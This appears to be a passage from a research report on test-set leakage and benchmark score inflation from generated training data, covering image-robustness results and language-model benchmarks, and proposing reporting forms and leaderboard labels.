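Existing results on robust models and new data are moderately reassuring. In *OODRobustBench*, Li evaluated 706 robust models on images from shifted distributions and against six kinds of attack that differ from the usual ones. Robustness was much worse under these shifts but had a strong positive linear relationship with robustness under the original conditions. If most progress on the original test sets had come from familiarity with particular test images, higher scores there should not predict higher scores elsewhere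 so well.

The correlation doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Because the 706 models range from weak to strong, a two-point shortfall among those trained on generated data would barely weaken it. The overall trend would also look linear if all of those models fell short by the same amount. Li has released the code and models, so researchers could check whether models trained on generated data do worse on new images than their original scores predict.

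## Generators pretrained on outside data

Researchers now use text-to-image models and large language models to generate training data for other models. The independence argument doesn't cover this practice, because these generators learn from huge collections of web data that may include the benchmark's own test images or questions. Outsiders often can't check, since many developers don't disclose their training data. Even a generator that has copied nothing can produce training data so similar to a benchmark that scores on the benchmark rise much more than general ability does.

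### How a test photograph could reach a classifier

Robustness researchers use ImageNet's validation images as the test set. Those images came from the web, so the training data of a text-to-image model that learned from billions of web pictures may well include some of them. The most direct way for this to raise a classifier's score would be for the generator to memorize a validation image and reproduce it in response to a prompt, and for the copy to get the right label. The right label is easier to get than the copy, because a researcher who prompts for a "tench" and labels the result as a tench will usually give a copied photograph its ImageNet label, even if the generator was never trained on ImageNet's labels.

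Memorization is probably the main obstacle. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), which includes the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues also tried to extract training pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model with public weights. They chose 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in its training data, generated 500 images from each caption, and found only about 100 copies. Prompts for ImageNet classes are much more generic than the original captions, so they should recover even fewer. But newer and larger models may memorize more, and the count includes only close copies.

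### Generated images on ImageNet

In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used generated images to reach 71.54% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, the highest score in this line of work. They write that earlier attempts to use such images on large datasets had brought limited improvements. Gowal and colleagues, for example, gained 0.86 points on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues varied the amount of generated data, the size of the classifier and the training strategy. They also found that oscillations in the training loss led to overfitting, and proposed ways to reduce this.

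The meaning of the 71.54% score depends on whether the generator learned only from ImageNet's training split or also from web pictures, which would be external data and might include test images. In their abstract, Wu and colleagues credit generated data and larger models but don't name the generator, its training data or a leakage check. Anyone who cites the score as evidence about generated data should establish these details first.

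The closest comparison used real photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% with AdvXL, a method for adversarially training very large models. Their training data was DataComp-1B, a public collection of more than a billion web pictures with captions. The difference of 0.54 points between the two records could be chance. Leaderboards commonly use only 5,000 ImageNet validation images because the attacks are slow. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of those images, the standard error of the difference would be

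√(0.10 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0045

or 0.45 points. On all 50,000 validation images it would be 0.14 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. In either case, the comparison can't show that generated images replace a billion web photographs unless the generator itself did without them.

Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on ImageNet, with an attack limit of 4/255. They generated four million images with LightningDiT, a recent diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and adversarially trained two classifiers with and without those images. With the generated images, robust accuracy rose from 49.40% to 54.34% for a convolutional network and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a vision transformer. These gains of 4.94 and 3.26 points are several times larger than the 2021 gain.

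Outside data still entered this pipeline in other ways. All the classifiers started from DINOv3, which Meta had pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures. The classifiers trained without generated images also started from it, so DINOv3 alone can't explain the gains, but it makes the scores unsuitable for comparison with those of models trained on ImageNet alone. It is less clear whether the generator also brought in outside data. Huang and colleagues note that developers of recent diffusion models speed up training by aligning the models' internal features with those of large pretrained encoders. LightningDiT's developers used a similar technique for the network that compresses its images. A generator can therefore list ImageNet as its only dataset and still pass on information from a much larger collection.

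### Classifiers trained only on generated images

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* that most classifiers trained only on images from web-trained generators score much worse than classifiers trained on photographs. If the generators passed on a great deal of information about ImageNet's test photographs, classifiers trained only on their images should score very well.

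The comparison covers three kinds of model. The supervised models learned from images that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts based on ImageNet class names. SynCLR, which is self-supervised, learned features from 600 million generated images without class labels. CLIP models learned to match images with their captions. The table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet images, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 1/255, and average accuracy over ten kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

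| Model | Training images | Clean | Under attack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million photographs | 80.1% | 16.7% | 53.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million photographs | 76.8% | 20.5% | 53.6% |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 5.1% | 25.4% |
| MoCo v3 (self-supervised) | 1.2 million photographs | 76.7% | 9.1% | 54.3% |
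| SynCLR (self-supervised) | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 6.2% | 49.9% |
| CLIP | 400 million photographs | 68.3% | 6.3% | 45.6% |
| CLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

SynCLR is the exception on clean images, but Singh and colleagues turned its features into a classifier by training a final layer on real ImageNet photographs, as they did for MoCo v3.

The two supervised models trained on generated images fall 26 and 37 points short of their counterparts on clean photographs. Any information about the test set in Stable Diffusion's images was therefore far too little to make up for the differences between those images and ImageNet. A leak that added a point or two could still go unnoticed in results like these. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models' confidence matches their accuracy fairly well on ImageNet because a generator trained on web pictures may already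 capture the distribution of ImageNet, which also came from the web. Under the definitions used here, knowledge of the distribution counts as external data but not as leakage.

None of these models used adversarial training, so their low accuracy under attack does not mean that generated images are bad for it. Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained one CIFAR-10 classifier entirely on generated images, and it reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% under AutoAttack with the larger limit of 8/255. Their generators had also been trained on CIFAR-10's own training photographs, whereas only a prompt guided Stable Diffusion toward images like ImageNet's.

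In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, mixing real photographs with generated images made up for the weakness of training on generated images alone. With 371 million images in total, CLIP models trained on photographs or on the mixture kept 12% of their clean accuracy under a single-step attack, while one trained only on generated images kept 4%. The researchers suggest that classifiers trained on photographs cope better with corruption because photographs already contain noise and blur, which generated images lack.

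The wording of the prompts also made a large difference. With 16 million images, a ViT-B reached 51% clean accuracy when the prompts were class names alone and 60% when they also included captions from BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures. An auditor should find out which pictures a captioning model described. Captions of ImageNet's training photographs would raise no new problem, but captions of the validation photographs would put descriptions of the test set into the prompts. The generator would then produce new pictures with the same objects, poses and backgrounds, and a search for copied pixels would not detect the leak.

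### A test set from the same generator

Generated images can also make up the test set, and a classifier trained on images from the same generator then has an advantage without having seen any test image. ImageNet-D provides a measurement. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, built this test set with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in three steps:

1. They prompted the model for objects from 113 ImageNet categories in combination with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field.
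2. They ran four existing classifiers on the results and kept images that all four got wrong.
3. They had people check that the remaining images really showed the intended object.

This left 4,835 images. Most of the difficulty comes from the selection in the second step. Before selection, one CLIP model correctly classified about 94% to 96% of the images, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet photographs. After selection, a ResNet-101 with 67.66% accuracy on ImageNet scored 12.64%.

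Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small pretrained network, ResNet-18, on different data. In one run they added generated images that the four classifiers had labelled correctly. These images can't overlap with the test set, which contains only images that those classifiers got wrong. The table also includes ObjectNet, a test set of real photographs of objects, taken by thousands of workers against controlled backgrounds.

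| Extra training data | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| More ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
| Images from the ImageNet-D generator | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

The generated images more than tripled accuracy on ImageNet-D, a gain of 19.26 points, but added only 4.61 points on ObjectNet and 0.88 on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues treat the result as evidence that varied generated images can make models more robust. The ObjectNet gain supports this, since it is larger than the gain from extra ImageNet photographs. But most of the improvement on ImageNet-D doesn't carry over to photographs. That part probably comes from learning how Stable Diffusion draws these objects, and perhaps from learning particular combinations of object and background, since the training and test images came from the same set of prompts.

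This isn't necessarily leakage, since the score can still be a fair estimate of accuracy on further images from the same process. But the score is misleading as a comparison between a model trained on Stable Diffusion's images and one trained on photographs. The classifier trained only on BigGAN images, described earlier, had the same problem in a more extreme form. The relevant check is whether the test set and the training data share a generator. Nearest-neighbour checks don't help here, because there are no copies to find.

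### Benchmark-adjacent text

Language-model developers face the same problem with generated questions and answers. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls benchmaxxing, or training on generated data that closely resembles a benchmark without containing its test set. It compares benchmaxxing with training directly on the test set, in models of several sizes.

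Their Inflation Score measures how much the added data widens the gap between a model's accuracy on the benchmark and its accuracy on a held-out set that tests the same capability. If *B* is benchmark accuracy and *H* is held-out accuracy, this amounts to

inflation = (*B* − *H*) with added data − (*B* − *H*) without it

This can be rearranged as the gain on the benchmark minus the gain on the held-out set, the same quantity proposed earlier for comparing CIFAR-10's test images with withheld photographs. For the ResNet-18 trained on images from the ImageNet-D generator, with ObjectNet as the held-out set, it is 19.26 − 4.61 = 14.65 points. That figure is rough because ObjectNet isn't matched to ImageNet-D. The network's accuracy on the two test sets differed by almost 13 points before it was trained on any generated images.

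Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on benchmark-adjacent data can inflate scores as much as training directly on the test set. How serious this is depends on how heavily the comparison model was trained on the test set. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Koyejo (2026) pretrained small language models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size, so matching the inflation from one copy is a much weaker result than matching the inflation from a thousand.

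Thankaraj and colleagues rewrote GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, to test whether the models with inflated scores had learned to reason. Their version, Factory-GSM, keeps the steps of each solution but changes the setting of the story. These models did substantially worse on it, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts specific to GSM8K.

A model's accuracy may drop on rewritten questions because it has information about the particular test questions or because it has become good at the benchmark's style in general. Only the first is test-set leakage as defined here. To tell them apart, an evaluator could write new problems in the original style and then change their settings as was done for the test questions. If the model loses as much accuracy on the rewritten new problems as on the rewritten test questions, it has specialized in the style. A larger loss on the test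 questions would point to leakage.

The usual ways of cleaning training data work poorly against this kind of inflation because they look for duplicates and near-duplicates of test questions. Some compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Thankaraj and colleagues found that gradient similarity detected the specialization better, though still imperfectly. A gradient shows how training on an example would change a model's weights, so two problems can have similar gradients even when they are worded very differently. This check requires both the training data and the model's weights, which limits its use by outsiders.

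They also audited 46 open-weight models and found patterns similar to those in their experiments. The audit is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments are. Developers rarely release a matching model trained without the generated data, so outsiders usually have no direct baseline for the Inflation Score.

Jailbreak benchmarks could have the same weakness. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to provide help it should refuse. Developers can train models on generated attack prompts before scoring them on public collections of attacks. If the generated prompts share the public benchmark's topics and templates, a model might learn to refuse that wording without becoming harder to attack in other ways. The experiments by Thankaraj and colleagues involved mathematics, so they don't establish that jailbreak scores are inflated or by how much. But their method would be easy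 to adapt. An evaluator could ask people who have not seen the benchmark to write new harmful requests, apply the same attacks to them, and compare the gains in refusal rate on the new requests and the benchmark. The test should also include harmless requests with similar wording, since a model that has only learned to react to the wording would refuse those too.

### What outsiders can still check

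When a generator's training data is public, an auditor can search it for the test set. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to web pictures with their captions. At 100 numbers per picture, the features for the whole list would take about 2.3 terabytes, so the search would be large but feasible. It would be incomplete, because many of the links no longer work and LAION has since replaced the original list with a cleaned version. An auditor could search DataComp-1B in the same way.

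Finding a test photograph in the generator's training data doesn't show that it leaked into the generated data. The auditor could take each match's caption, generate several hundred images from it, and look for copies. If even the original caption produces none, a generic prompt is unlikely to produce one. The auditor could also score the classifier separately on the matched test images and check whether generated data helped more on them than on the others, as suggested earlier for duplicates in CIFAR-100.

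If the training data is secret, the best evidence comes from test items that did not exist when the generator was trained. These items need to be newer than the latest training cutoff of any component, including captioning models, filters and pretrained weights. For image generators, that means photographs taken after the cutoff, and for language models, questions written after it. The new CIFAR-10 photographs that Recht and colleagues collected work well for generators trained only on the benchmark's training set, but not for those trained on web data, because the photographs were on the web long before developers assembled the data for today's text-to-image models.

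A reasonably small collection would be enough to reveal large inflation. Suppose generated data adds five points of robust accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the classifiers trained with and without it disagree on 15% of the images. With 5,000 new photographs, the difference between the gains on the two sets has a standard error of

√(0.15/50,000 + 0.15/5,000) ≈ 0.0057

or 0.57 points. If a third of the gain were specific to the validation images, the gain on the new photographs would be 1.7 points smaller, about three standard errors. New photographs also come from newer cameras and show newer objects, so a smaller gain could reflect the change in distribution instead of leakage. The same change complicates membership inference on generators with public weights. A denoising loss that is lower on validation images than on new photographs may only show that the generator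 is more familiar with older pictures.

Rewriting test items avoids some of the work of collecting new ones, as Factory-GSM shows for text. There is no equally clean method for images, because software that changes a photograph's background leaves its own traces. An auditor who uses a generator to alter test images should at least choose a different one from the generator that supplied the training data.

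For language models, evaluators can also fine-tune every model on the same task-related data before comparing them. If one model leads only because it was already trained on such data, its lead should shrink once the others are trained on it too. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't correct for test questions that a model has memorized.

Teams able to train classifiers can also compare the web-trained generator with one trained only on the benchmark's training split. They would train the same classifier on an equal number of images from each generator, then test both versions on the official test set and on new photographs. If the web-trained generator's advantage is about the same on both sets, the outside data has probably made the classifier more robust. An advantage only on the official test set would suggest leakage, or training data unusually well suited to that benchmark.

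## What a robustness paper should report

Much of the investigation described so far would be unnecessary if papers reported a few facts their authors already know. Whoever trained a generator can state in one line which images it was trained on, which an outsider may need days to find out. Pan and colleagues have called for new evaluation protocols for models trained on generated data, and a standard reporting form would be an easy first step.

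### A form with two levels

Authors can complete the minimum level of such a form from their own records. The fuller level requires extra computation and matters most when the generator was trained on images from the web. The fourth column shows whether an item still matters when the generator, the labelling classifier and any filter were all trained only on the benchmark's training split.

| Level | Item | What the paper should state | Does it matter for a training-set-only pipeline? | Cost |
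|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Generator | Name, version, and the exact images it trained on, with their number | Yes, because this is how readers learn that the pipeline is of this kind | Minutes, or an email to the developers of a public checkpoint |
| Minimum | Labels and filters | The classifier behind each, its training data, and the image counts before and after filtering | Yes, for the same reason | Minutes |
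| Minimum | Generated images | The number in the pool, the number the classifier processed, and their share of each batch | Yes, for comparing models | Minutes |
| Minimum | Selection steps | For each choice, the images used to score the options and the number of options | Yes | Minutes with a log of the runs; much longer without one |
| Minimum | Pretrained components | Every network trained elsewhere, and on what | "None" is enough | Minutes |
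| Fuller | Search for near-copies | The distance, the threshold, the share of planted copies recovered, and the closest pairs as pictures | Optional | About a day |
| Fuller | Second test set | Robust accuracy on a cleaned or new test set, with a 95% interval | Yes | Under a quarter of a standard evaluation |
| Fuller | Release | The generated images and their labels | Optional, but it settles many questions | Hosting for about 300 gigabytes |

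The form includes the number of options because the possible bias depends on it. If a paper reports choosing among 20 classifiers by test score, a reader can use the bound given earlier to calculate that the choice added at most 1.2 points. The reader can't calculate this limit from a paper that reports only that the model was tuned.

If a generator was trained only on the benchmark's training set, authors can skip the most laborious checks, which are searching the generator's training data for test images and collecting photographs newer than a web crawl. A search for near-copies then mainly catches mistakes, such as a program that loaded both splits. But authors may still have made choices based on test scores, and duplicates between the splits remain, so they should still report the selection steps and a second test score, especially on CIFAR-100, where duplicates are more common.

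The estimates in the table are for a CIFAR-10 pool of 100 million images. If a GPU computes features for 5,000 small images per second, the whole pool takes about five and a half hours. Comparing the features with those of the test set takes minutes more, and then someone has to look at the closest pairs.

Scoring a second test set takes less compute than the standard evaluation, which attacks 10,000 images. Using both the replacement images in ciFAIR-10 and all of CIFAR-10.1 adds about 2,300. Authors should also score a baseline trained without generated images.

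The 100 million images take up 307 gigabytes uncompressed. Authors who can't host that much could release the generator's weights, the sampling program and the random seeds, along with a checksum of the pool. Anyone who wanted the images would then need the compute to generate them again, and small rounding differences between machines might keep the new pool from matching the checksum.

### The form for a 2021 model

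The best CIFAR-10 model by Gowal and colleagues, which reached 66.10% with 100 million DDPM images, is a useful test of the form. Their paper describes the pipeline in detail but doesn't give enough information to complete several fields.

| Item | What the paper states | What a reader can infer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | A public DDPM checkpoint, trained only on the 50,000 training images | | Which file it was, and how its developers chose it |
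| Labels | A 28-layer network, trained on the training split, with 95.68% test accuracy | The same network labelled all 100 million images | How they chose this network |
| Filter | A filter for BigGAN and VDVAE images | No filter for DDPM images | Confirmation, since the matching results in the paper by Rebuffi and colleagues suggest otherwise |
| Generated images | 100 million images and 2,000 epochs | The classifier processed 100 million images in total, including real ones | The share of real images in each batch |
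| Stopping point and final model | Robust accuracy on 1,024 validation images; the better of two models | These images came from the training split, so the generator had trained on them | The source of the validation images |
| Mixing ratio | Test accuracy for a range of ratios | They may have chosen the ratio by test accuracy | Which images they used for the choice |
| Pretrained components | The generator and labelling classifier learned from the training split alone | The robust classifier started from random weights | An explicit statement about the robust classifier |
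| Search for near-copies | Nearest neighbours of 10,000 images from the one-million-image set | | A search of the full pool |
| Second test set and interval | A standard deviation of 0.39 points across ten baseline runs | A 95% interval of about 65.2% to 67.0% | A score on a second test set |
| Release | All generated datasets are online | The one-million-image set is among them | Whether this includes the 100 million images |

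The most serious risk is that the generator or the labelling classifier learned from the test images, and the paper's statements about both address it. The missing facts probably matter much less. For example, if Gowal and colleagues picked the best of ten mixing ratios by test accuracy, the bias would be at most 1.1 points, far less than the model's gain of 8.96 points.

Filling in the form also shows that the headline number of images is slightly misleading. At 50,000 images per epoch, 2,000 epochs come to exactly 100 million images, including any real photographs in the batches. Part of the pool therefore went unused unless every batch contained only generated images.

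### A statement that a paper could use

Most of the form fits into four sentences. A CIFAR-10 paper might write the following, with its own numbers in place of these invented ones:

> We trained the generator, a class-conditional EDM, on 49,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the other 1,000 for validation. We used 20 million generated images, unfiltered, and labeled each with the class we had requested. We chose the generator checkpoint by FID against the 49,000 images, and chose the mixing ratio, stopping point and final model from 24 training runs by robust accuracy on the 1,000 validation images. The Inception network used to compute FID was the only component trained on other data. We evaluated the final model on the test set once, after making every choice, and robust accuracy was 67.1% (95% interval 66.2% to 68.0%), or 66.9% without the 286 test images that have a duplicate in the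 training split.

Many papers would write only "we use no external data". That sentence could describe the same pipeline, but also one whose authors picked the best of 100 classifiers by test score. Depending on what the authors count as external, it could even describe one with a labelling classifier pretrained on ImageNet or a generator trained on the test set.

The longer statement is also easier to prove wrong. If a reader finds that the training program loads 50,000 images instead of 49,000, they know that the generator was trained on the validation set. "No external data" is much harder to contradict, because anyone defending it can always say that it meant something narrower.

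### What general checklists ask

Researchers in other fields already have forms for reporting leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed model info sheets for ML-based science, their term for research that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Authors have to argue that the training and test sets stayed separate, that every input to the model is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about. The need seems to be growing. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list of papers affected by leakage and similar errors had reached 648, in 30 fields.

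The *Model Info Sheet* template has 21 questions, nine of them about the train-test split. Authors list every step of preprocessing, modelling and evaluation, and explain how each one kept the training and test data apart. They also say whether the dataset contains duplicates and, if so, how they handled them.

None of the template's questions mentions generated data or pretrained components. An author could list image generation as a preprocessing step, but the template's examples of preprocessing are filling in missing values, normalizing features and selecting rows. Someone who downloads a generator may not think of its training as a step in their own pipeline, and the question about duplicates would not prompt them to compare generated images with test images.

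Kapoor and Narayanan tried the idea on political science papers that predict civil wars. Of the 12 they found with complete code and data, four claimed that complex models were better than logistic regression, a much older method, and all four had leakage. Correcting it eliminated the complex models' advantage in three papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that info sheets would have exposed every one. That is plausible, though they already knew what the errors were. An author who hasn't noticed a mistake might describe the step as it was supposed to work.

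*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a later, broader checklist of 32 items in eight modules, which 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. Under one item, authors are asked to justify that preprocessing and modelling "only use information from the training dataset". Read strictly, this covers the generator, the labelling classifier and the filter, so it is closer to the minimum form than anything in the other schemes. Other items cover duplicates between the splits, the method of choosing the final model, and uncertainty estimates.

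But REFORMS is not meant for robustness papers. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research on machine-learning methods, such as a typical NeurIPS paper, because the model's performance is often the claim itself in such work. They add that parts of the checklist could still be useful for these papers, particularly when a benchmark influences which methods people apply in practice.

Robustness researchers usually use the checklists of machine-learning conferences. An early one, *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), includes items for details of the training, validation and test splits, an explanation of any excluded data, and a description of newly collected data. Authors may not think of generated images as collected.

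The current checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has 16 questions, and the organizers reject papers that leave it out. Its questions cover how authors split the data and chose their settings, what their error bars measure, how much computing they used, and which versions of existing datasets and models they relied on. Authors could answer all of these without disclosing what their generator had trained on. Another question covers large language models that are important to the method, but not other generative models, so authors don't have to declare a diffusion model there, even if it supplied most of their training images.

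NeurIPS (2026) requires authors in its evaluations and datasets track to document and host synthetic datasets just like real ones, and to provide a smaller sample of any dataset over 4 gigabytes (about 1.3 million uncompressed CIFAR-sized images). These rules cover only submissions that introduce new data. A paper about a training method would normally go to the main track, whose checklist asks for documentation of new datasets only if the authors release them.

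Most of these gaps would close if authors were also asked what data was used to train every model that produced, labelled or selected their training data. There is some evidence that adding questions changes what authors do. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results. The next year, after the conference introduced a checklist that recommended but did not require providing them, more than 75% did. Other pressures to share code may have contributed to the increase.

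### Labels for leaderboards

Leaderboards could show the most important answers beside each score. RobustBench's present mark for extra data doesn't separate models trained with generated images from those trained without them. Three labels would do so:

- training split only, for models that use no generated images and no outside data
- generated from the training split, for models whose generator, labelling classifier and filter all learned from that split alone
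- external, for models with any component that learned from other data

The notes and marks on RobustBench give a rough idea of how its 38 CIFAR-100 entries would divide.

| Label | Entries | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training split only | 19 | 32.52% |
| Generated from the training split | 11 | 42.66% |
| External | 8 | 41.80% |

These counts assume that the generators of the synthetic images were all trained on CIFAR-100's training split, which the notes do not establish. The MeanSparse entry is counted with the model it modifies. MixedNUTS, the best external entry, combines two networks, one trained with 50 million synthetic images, and RobustBench appears to mark the whole entry as using extra data. A combined entry should count as external if any of its components is external.

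The labels make some comparisons much easier. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* has the best model that uses only the training split, and it also has an entry that uses 50 million synthetic images. The second entry reaches 39.18%, 6.7 points higher than the first, with a slightly smaller network.

Part of the 6.7 points may come from longer training, so each entry should also show its training compute. Gowal and colleagues trained their 70-layer network for 400 epochs in six hours on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips, so the 2,000-epoch run presumably took about 30 hours. Such hours are easy to record but can't be compared directly with another group's GPU hours. The number of images processed, multiplied by the number of attack steps per image, doesn't depend on the hardware.

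The number of images processed is informative even without the attack steps. Wang and colleagues set the 2023 record with the same kind of network, which also processed 100 million images during training, so processing more images can't explain the improvement of about 4.6 points. The computing used for the generator should have its own column, though authors who downloaded a checkpoint may have to leave it blank.

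A fourth value, "unknown", would be better than a guess for old entries whose authors no longer answer emails. RobustBench already uses "unknown" in the column that shows whether AutoAttack's result may be unreliable.

### Objections to more reporting

Authors already fill in many forms. In 2026, CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, added another by requiring every submission to include a report on the computing it used. That form is a reasonable model for limiting the burden because it separates required sections, such as hardware, from optional ones. The minimum level proposed here would add about a paragraph to a paper.

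The fuller level is a burden for a small group, and reviewers shouldn't reject a paper for leaving it out. The NeurIPS checklist similarly allows authors to answer "no" with a reason, such as that error bars would take too much computing. Kapoor and colleagues let authors and referees decide which REFORMS items are relevant to a study.

A more serious objection is that nobody can verify what authors write. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) gives an example. OpenAI reported excellent results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and said there was no contamination. Others later found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. They could check this because the problems had dates. CIFAR-10's photographs can't be checked this way, so an outsider has to rely on code, weights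 and released images.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their info sheets have this weakness. Nobody can check the answers without the code and data, and wrong answers may give reviewers false confidence. But they argue that precise claims are easier to challenge than omissions, which is also the main argument for the four-sentence statement.

Authors should therefore release their materials when they publish, not promise them for later. REFORMS cites a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share data on request. For 1,669 of those papers, they did not. Letting reviewers see the answers also helps. At CVPR, only a separate committee reads the computing reports, and CVPR says the reports do not affect acceptance. This may encourage honest answers about computing, but a statement about leakage has to be in the paper, where readers can question it.

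Full verification is probably too much to ask of a leaderboard. REFORMS describes a journal issue whose editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven. It would be far quicker for a maintainer to open the generator's training program, see which split it loads, and mark the label as checked. Entries without this mark would rest on the authors' word, as all entries do now.

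The last objection is that more labels would split the ranking into categories too small to be interesting. Three labels don't seem to cause this problem on CIFAR-100, where the smallest category would have eight entries. Adding a few brackets for compute and network size would cause it, because the 38 entries would be spread across dozens of categories. Leaderboards can avoid this by keeping one ranking and showing the label, image count and compute as columns that readers can sort and filter.
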